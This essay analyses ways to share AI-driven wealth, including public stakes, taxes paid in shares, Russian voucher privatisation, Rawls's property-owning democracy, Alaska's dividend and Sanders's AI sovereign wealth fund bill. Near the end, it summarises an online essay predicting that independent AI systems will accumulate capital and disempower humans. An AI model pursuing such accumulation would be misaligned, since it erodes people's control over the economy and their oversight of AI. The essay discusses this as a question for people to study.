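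Parliament could also double the tax, and then each citizen would get 4. But Growiec and colleagues expect capital owners to lobby for a UBI that grows more slowly than profits. They think a UBI would keep up only if it were formally linked to capital income, as shares already are.

If the state waits to buy until the market knows that profit will triple, a 20 percent stake costs 1,200 instead of 400. Borrowing that sum at 5 percent costs 60 a year, exactly what the stake earns once profit has tripled. Buying shares at the market price redistributes nothing on average, whenever the state does it, because the price already includes the profits that investors expect. An early buyer gains if AI turns out to be more profitable than the market expected. Korinek and Lockwood value public stakes as insurance for this reason. The stakes pay most if wages, and the taxes on them, collapse. If AI disappoints,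 the stakes earn little, but the country still has its wage taxes.

### Corporate tax in shares

A state can collect shares as a tax instead of buying them. The economist Dean Baker, whose argument Avi-Yonah summarises, would replace the American corporate tax of 21 percent with public ownership of 21 percent of each company. He reasons that the government is already a kind of partner, because it takes 21 percent of the profits and bears part of the losses by letting firms deduct them. The legal scholars Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz want a version for the largest AI firms, and Senator Sanders's bill draws on their work. One attraction is that a company could no longer report high profits to its investors and low ones to the tax authority, because the state would receive whatever other shareholders receive.

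Avi-Yonah objects that collecting shares every year, rather than once, could dilute private owners completely. If the state took 21 percent of the company each year, they would hold less than half after three years and under 10 percent after ten. Letting the firm pay its ordinary tax bill in shares would dilute them more slowly. In the example, a 21 percent tax comes to 21, about 1 percent of a company worth 2,000, so the state would own roughly a tenth after ten years.

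The drawback of collecting once is that investors may fear the government will do it again. Korinek and Lockwood call an unexpected one-time tax on existing capital impractical for this reason, although they explain that it is better in theory than taxing capital's normal return every year, because nobody can undo an investment already made. They recommend public stakes partly to avoid this fear, but a compulsory handover of shares is itself a one-time tax on capital. Baker's version should worry investors less, because the shares would replace a tax they already expect to pay.

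### What happens when people can sell

Growiec and colleagues argue for a ban on selling UBC holdings but don't test the argument against any real distribution of shares. Russia's voucher privatisation is one they could have used. From October 1992 the government gave almost every citizen a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles. People could exchange the voucher for shares in state companies, put it into an investment fund or sell it for cash. Many sold while inflation was destroying their savings.

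The programme ended in mid-1994. Two years later, managers and employees owned nearly 60 percent of the average privatised firm and outside investors owned about a third, according to surveys in *Kremlin Capitalism* (1997) by Joseph Blasi, Maya Kroumova and Douglas Kruse. Sergei Guriev and Andrei Rachinsky found in *The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism* (2005) that by 2003 just 22 business groups controlled about 40 percent of sales in a large sample of Russian industry.

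Resale explains only part of this. The rules let employees and managers buy a majority of their own firm on favourable terms, so insiders had an advantage from the start. In 1995 and 1996 the government also let well-connected bankers acquire large stakes in major oil and metals companies through the "loans for shares" auctions. A ban on selling vouchers would not have prevented the insider purchases or the auctions.

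So the Russian case supports limits on selling, but less strongly than the final ownership figures suggest. A ban on selling also doesn't help someone who needs money now and whose shares pay no dividend. That person would be better off with the tax-funded 2 a year, or with shares in a fund that has to pay out cash. Such a fund could let people keep their shares for life but not sell them, borrow against them or leave them to anyone. For the recipient, this would be much like a UBI, except that parliament couldn't reduce it just by changing a tax rate.

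## Rawls's argument that transfers leave power concentrated

A tax and a set of shares can bring citizens the same money, so the case for spreading ownership must rest partly on something other than income. The American philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known reason in *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001). He argued that a society can guarantee everyone a decent income and still be unjust, because the few people who own its capital will also control its economy and much of its politics.

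### The regimes Rawls compared

Rawls judged economic systems by two principles of justice. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties. The second allows inequalities only if people with similar talent and effort have similar prospects, whatever class they were born into, and only if the inequalities benefit the worst-off. He called the last condition the difference principle.

The first principle also protects what Rawls called the fair value of the political liberties. Citizens with similar ability and motivation should have roughly the same chance of influencing policy and winning office, whatever their wealth. An equal legal right to take part is not enough. *Fair Value of Political Liberty and Ownership of the Means of Production* (Edmundson, 2014) gives the example of free speech, which is worth more to a newspaper owner than to someone with no time to read a newspaper.

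Welfare-state capitalism, as Rawls defined it, fails this test. It may pay generous benefits, but it permits "a small class to have a near monopoly of the means of production". A property-owning democracy also has markets and private firms, but its laws keep capital and skills widely held from the start. Rawls took the name from the economist James Meade. O'Neill (2009) explains in *Liberty, Equality and Property-Owning Democracy* that Meade wanted heavy taxes on inheritances and large gifts, a fairly equal redistribution of that capital, and more spending on public education.

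Rawls thought that property-owning democracy and liberal socialism could both satisfy his two principles of justice. Under liberal socialism, the public owns the means of production, while firms compete in markets, people choose their own jobs and voters choose the government. He rejected state socialism with a command economy. He thought the choice between property-owning democracy and liberal socialism should depend on a country's history and traditions, a position that Thomas (2017), in *The Demands of Democratic Ownership*, calls "principled agnosticism". People often assume instead that he favoured property-owning democracy alone. Huang and Manning, for instance, write that he ranked it above every other system he analysed, including various forms of socialism. Edmundson thinks Rawls should have chosen socialism, because prudent drafters of a constitution wouldn't risk leaving the largest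 industries in private hands.

Applied to AI, Rawls's argument is against concentrated private ownership, but it doesn't show that citizens should hold shares individually rather than through the state.

### The argument applied to AI

Huang and Manning draw on Rawls to argue against both UBI and the Windfall Clause. Both schemes leave ownership unchanged and rely on the owners to hand over money later. By then, the owners may be too powerful for everyone else to make them pay. Ordinary people have some bargaining power today because firms need workers and governments need taxpayers. If AI does most of the work, they lose much of that power and have to hope that nobody reduces their payments.

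Huang and Manning therefore prefer predistribution. Their main historical example is the GI Bill of 1944, which gave American veterans education and loans for homes and businesses. But the bill worked in an economy where skilled people could earn good wages. If AI can do skilled work too, training won't help much, though Huang and Manning answer that people can still own AI assets. So under broad automation their argument is mostly about capital.

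It has four premises:

1. Transfers leave the ownership of capital concentrated.
2. Concentrated ownership gives the owners disproportionate political influence.
3. The owners can use that influence to cut the transfers, so transfers are insecure.
4. Spreading ownership would spread power as well.

The Windfall Clause partly avoids the third. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a firm will find it harder to lobby away an early promise than a later tax, but they concede that control stays in private hands.

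### What a large transfer does to fortunes

Suppose someone owns $100 billion of capital, earns 5 percent a year on it and spends 1 percent of the capital each year. The fortune grows by 4 percent a year and reaches about $324 billion after 30 years. A 20 percent tax on the income slows the growth to 3 percent a year, so the fortune reaches about $243 billion. The tax would have to be 80 percent to stop the growth.

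So the first premise holds for moderate transfers but not for very large ones. It is also weaker if recipients save their payments and buy capital, which they can do only while they have something else to live on.

Handing out capital doesn't keep ownership spread out either, unless something stops it from concentrating again. O'Neill discusses Bruce Ackerman and Anne Alstott's proposal to give every young adult $80,000, paid for by inheritance taxes. People would start out more equal, but large differences in ownership could still develop within each generation. A property-owning democracy therefore needs to keep taxing inheritances and large gifts. This is a problem for Huang and Manning, who doubt that a government will be able to tax the owners of AI. Spreading ownership early would make those owners less powerful, but a government would still need to tax them.

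### Keeping wealth out of politics

O'Neill accepts that wealth buys influence in today's democracies but doubts that spreading ownership is the only remedy. A welfare state could limit political donations, fund parties publicly and provide public forums for debate without changing who owns its companies. Rawls himself recommended measures like these when he answered the socialist charge that equal liberties under capitalism are merely formal. O'Neill asks why a welfare state couldn't use them too if they are good enough for that purpose. In *Background Justice over Time*, Schefczyk similarly complains that Rawls never compared his preferred system with a welfare state that guarantees fair political equality.

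In *How (Not) to Criticise the Welfare State* (2015), the philosopher Christian Schemmel defends the welfare state by arguing that a universal system like Sweden's has done fairly well by egalitarian standards and has proved stable. He admits that it can't satisfy all of Rawls's requirements, but he would make up the difference with democratic socialism, not property-owning democracy. Sweden's system is certainly better than the welfare state Rawls described, but it is a less reassuring guide to an automated economy. Strong unions helped to build it, and unions are strong when employers need workers.

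Campaign finance rules also miss some of the influence that owners have. Furendal (2024), in *Collective ownership of AI*, points out that companies can affect policy simply by choosing where to invest. Politicians who want the jobs will offer tax breaks and subsidies, and may not even consider a policy that would drive the company away. A ban on donations does nothing about this. Donations are hard enough to control: the US Supreme Court has blocked limits on independent political spending, and Senator Bernie Sanders complains that AI companies' ability to spend against their opponents in elections makes it harder to negotiate with them, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*. So even strict campaign finance rules would leave the second premise partly standing.­

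O'Neill thinks Rawls has a better argument that doesn't depend on elections. If a small elite made every decision about investment and production, and the government then equalised everyone's income, the elite would still decide what jobs exist and how the economy develops. People who lived on the payments might also come to see themselves as dependents. O'Neill concludes that the difference principle, which covers authority and self-respect as well as money, requires wider control of capital.

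### Pensioners, property and Alaska

Trammell and Ho think it may be too fatalistic to expect transfers to disappear once people's labour loses its value. Nearly every developed country already makes large payments to people whose labour has little market value, especially the elderly. Rich taxpayers keep paying because the legal system punishes those who don't, and everyone else's taxes pay for that system. Trammell and Ho still understand why people would want a stronger guarantee.

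Pensioners are an imperfect comparison because they live alongside a larger working population, most of whom expect to draw a pension themselves one day. In a fully automated economy, no such workers would be there to support the payments. But the recipients would make up almost the whole electorate, which should help them as long as elections still decide who governs.

Property depends on the state too. A share is worth something only if courts enforce the owner's rights. A legislature can also tax its dividends or take ownership of part of the company.

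Alaska is a partial test, because its residents receive payments from capital that the public owns. The state has invested some of its oil revenue in the Alaska Permanent Fund since the 1970s and paid an annual dividend since 1982. In 2015 each eligible resident received $2,072. The following year, after oil prices had collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend, and the payment fell to $1,022. The state's Supreme Court upheld the veto in 2017, ruling that the dividend needs a yearly appropriation like other spending. Politicians have since set the amount each year instead of following the formula in state law. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022, including a one-off energy payment, and $1,000 in 2025.

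The fund survived, and the state constitution protects its principal. The politicians cut residents' payments because the state needed the money for other things and had no personal income tax. Public ownership protected the capital but not the income, which was about as vulnerable to cuts as a tax-funded UBI would have been. Shares in residents' own names would have been harder to cut, although Alaska could have taxed them.

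### What shareholders control

The fourth premise is the weakest. Furendal notes that in large companies with many small shareholders, managers usually hold the real power. Founders may also keep shares with extra votes. Suppose a company has 100 shares, and its founder owns 14 that carry ten votes each, while the other 86 carry one vote each. Even if citizens owned all 86, the founder could outvote them by 140 to 86. Furendal's extreme real example is Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg is the controlling shareholder, chair and chief executive.

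Owning shares may still change how people vote in political elections. In *Stock Ownership and Political Behavior* (2016), Markku Kaustia, Samuli Knüpfer and Sami Torstila studied customer-owned Finnish companies that became listed firms, which turned many customers into shareholders. They compared changes in voting in the affected areas with changes elsewhere. The conversions raised the right-of-centre vote share by 1.7 to 3.0 percentage points.

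This political effect may not be the one Huang and Manning want. If people with AI shares start to vote like investors, they may defend their dividends and also oppose rules that would lower the share price. The effect could differ elsewhere. In *Valuing Peace* (2019), Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo gave randomly chosen Israeli voters Israeli or Palestinian financial assets to trade for up to seven weeks before the 2015 election. Those voters moved towards parties more supportive of the peace process. Neither study tests whether shareholders gain any control over companies.

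The online essay *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* doubts that humans would keep power even if they owned all the capital. Before the Industrial Revolution, European aristocrats owned most of the land and ran the governments. Within 100 to 200 years they had lost their dominance, because growth came from factories, railways and other new kinds of capital, much of it in new firms. The essay predicts that AI will also create new kinds of capital, and that independent AI systems will gradually accumulate capital of their own. One reader replied that the heirs of the nobility are still rich on average. If so, the aristocrats' property protected their descendants' incomes much better than their power.

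### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, would give the public both money and control through ownership. A one-time tax, payable in stock, would give the public a 50 percent stake in AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. A payout of 5 percent a year would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American.

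It is unclear how the fund would pay this. Roll Call reports that the fund could not sell its shares and that Sanders expects company dividends to supply the money. If private shareholders received the same dividends on their half, the companies would have to pay $700 billion a year. That is more than the nearly $600 billion of AI investment projected for the United States in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). The bill also relies on annual appropriations, so a future Congress could cut this dividend, as Alaska's politicians cut theirs.

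Seven commissioners would vote the shares. The president would nominate them from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Sanders says fewer than a dozen "Big Tech oligarchs" now dictate the future of AI, so the number of people in charge would not change much. But the commissioners would answer to elected politicians, and private owners would keep half the stock. If all shares had equal votes, the commissioners could block an ordinary shareholder resolution but couldn't pass one without some private support.

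But the government's reach would be very wide. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* lists data centres, computing infrastructure and advanced robotics among the businesses covered, which could bring in parts of Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft and SpaceX. Whenever a company issued more shares, it would have to give the government half of the increase. The American Action Forum, in *AI: Brought to You by the Feds?*, objects that the government would sit on the boards of competing firms and might manage the industry as a whole instead of letting them compete. The government would also regulate these firms and buy from them.

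In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) reply that the alternative is to let a handful of companies remake work and public discussion without a meaningful public say. They are less happy with the Trump administration's purchases of company stakes, such as 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel, because there was little or no public debate about them.

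The bill would spread the income widely but mostly move the power to the state. Whether citizens gained any of it would depend on how well they could control the commissioners through elections. In Rawls's terms, this is closer to liberal socialism than to property-owning democracy, so he would not have rejected it just because the state holds the shares. But he imagined competing firms with their own democratic management, perhaps by workers' councils, while under this bill one commission would vote in all of them.

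### Buying, taking or accepting the shares

O'Keefe and colleagues considered a more dispersed design, in which a fund would hold AI shares and give each member of the public a vote that they couldn't sell. They liked that it would share control, but doubted that anyone could set it up. Large stakes would be extremely expensive. Directors could use a "poison pill", which lets other shareholders buy new shares at a discount once one buyer's stake passes a threshold, often only 10 to 15 percent. Holding stakes in several competitors could attract antitrust scrutiny. At Alphabet, Google's parent company, the ownership structure makes it impossible to buy meaningful control.

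Taking shares by law avoids the purchase price and the poison pills. But O'Keefe and colleagues warn that an American court could treat this as a taking of private property and require compensation. The Congressional Research Service also says that companies or their shareholders might challenge the Sanders bill under the Constitution. If the government had to pay the full market price, the bill would redistribute control but no wealth.

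OpenAI proposed a milder version in April 2026, a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a stake in the growth AI produces. The American Action Forum cites reports that OpenAI could donate shares to start it. A donation would avoid a dispute over compensation, but OpenAI would decide how many shares to give and whether they carried voting rights. Sanders told reporters that the public also needs to be able to say no to harmful AI developments, which goes further than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has advocated.

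Neither plan was close to becoming law when the Congressional Research Service reviewed them in late August 2026. The White House had talked with AI companies about government stakes but had released no details by July. Roll Call described Sanders's bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. If it hasn't passed when that Congress ends in January 2027, he will have to reintroduce it.
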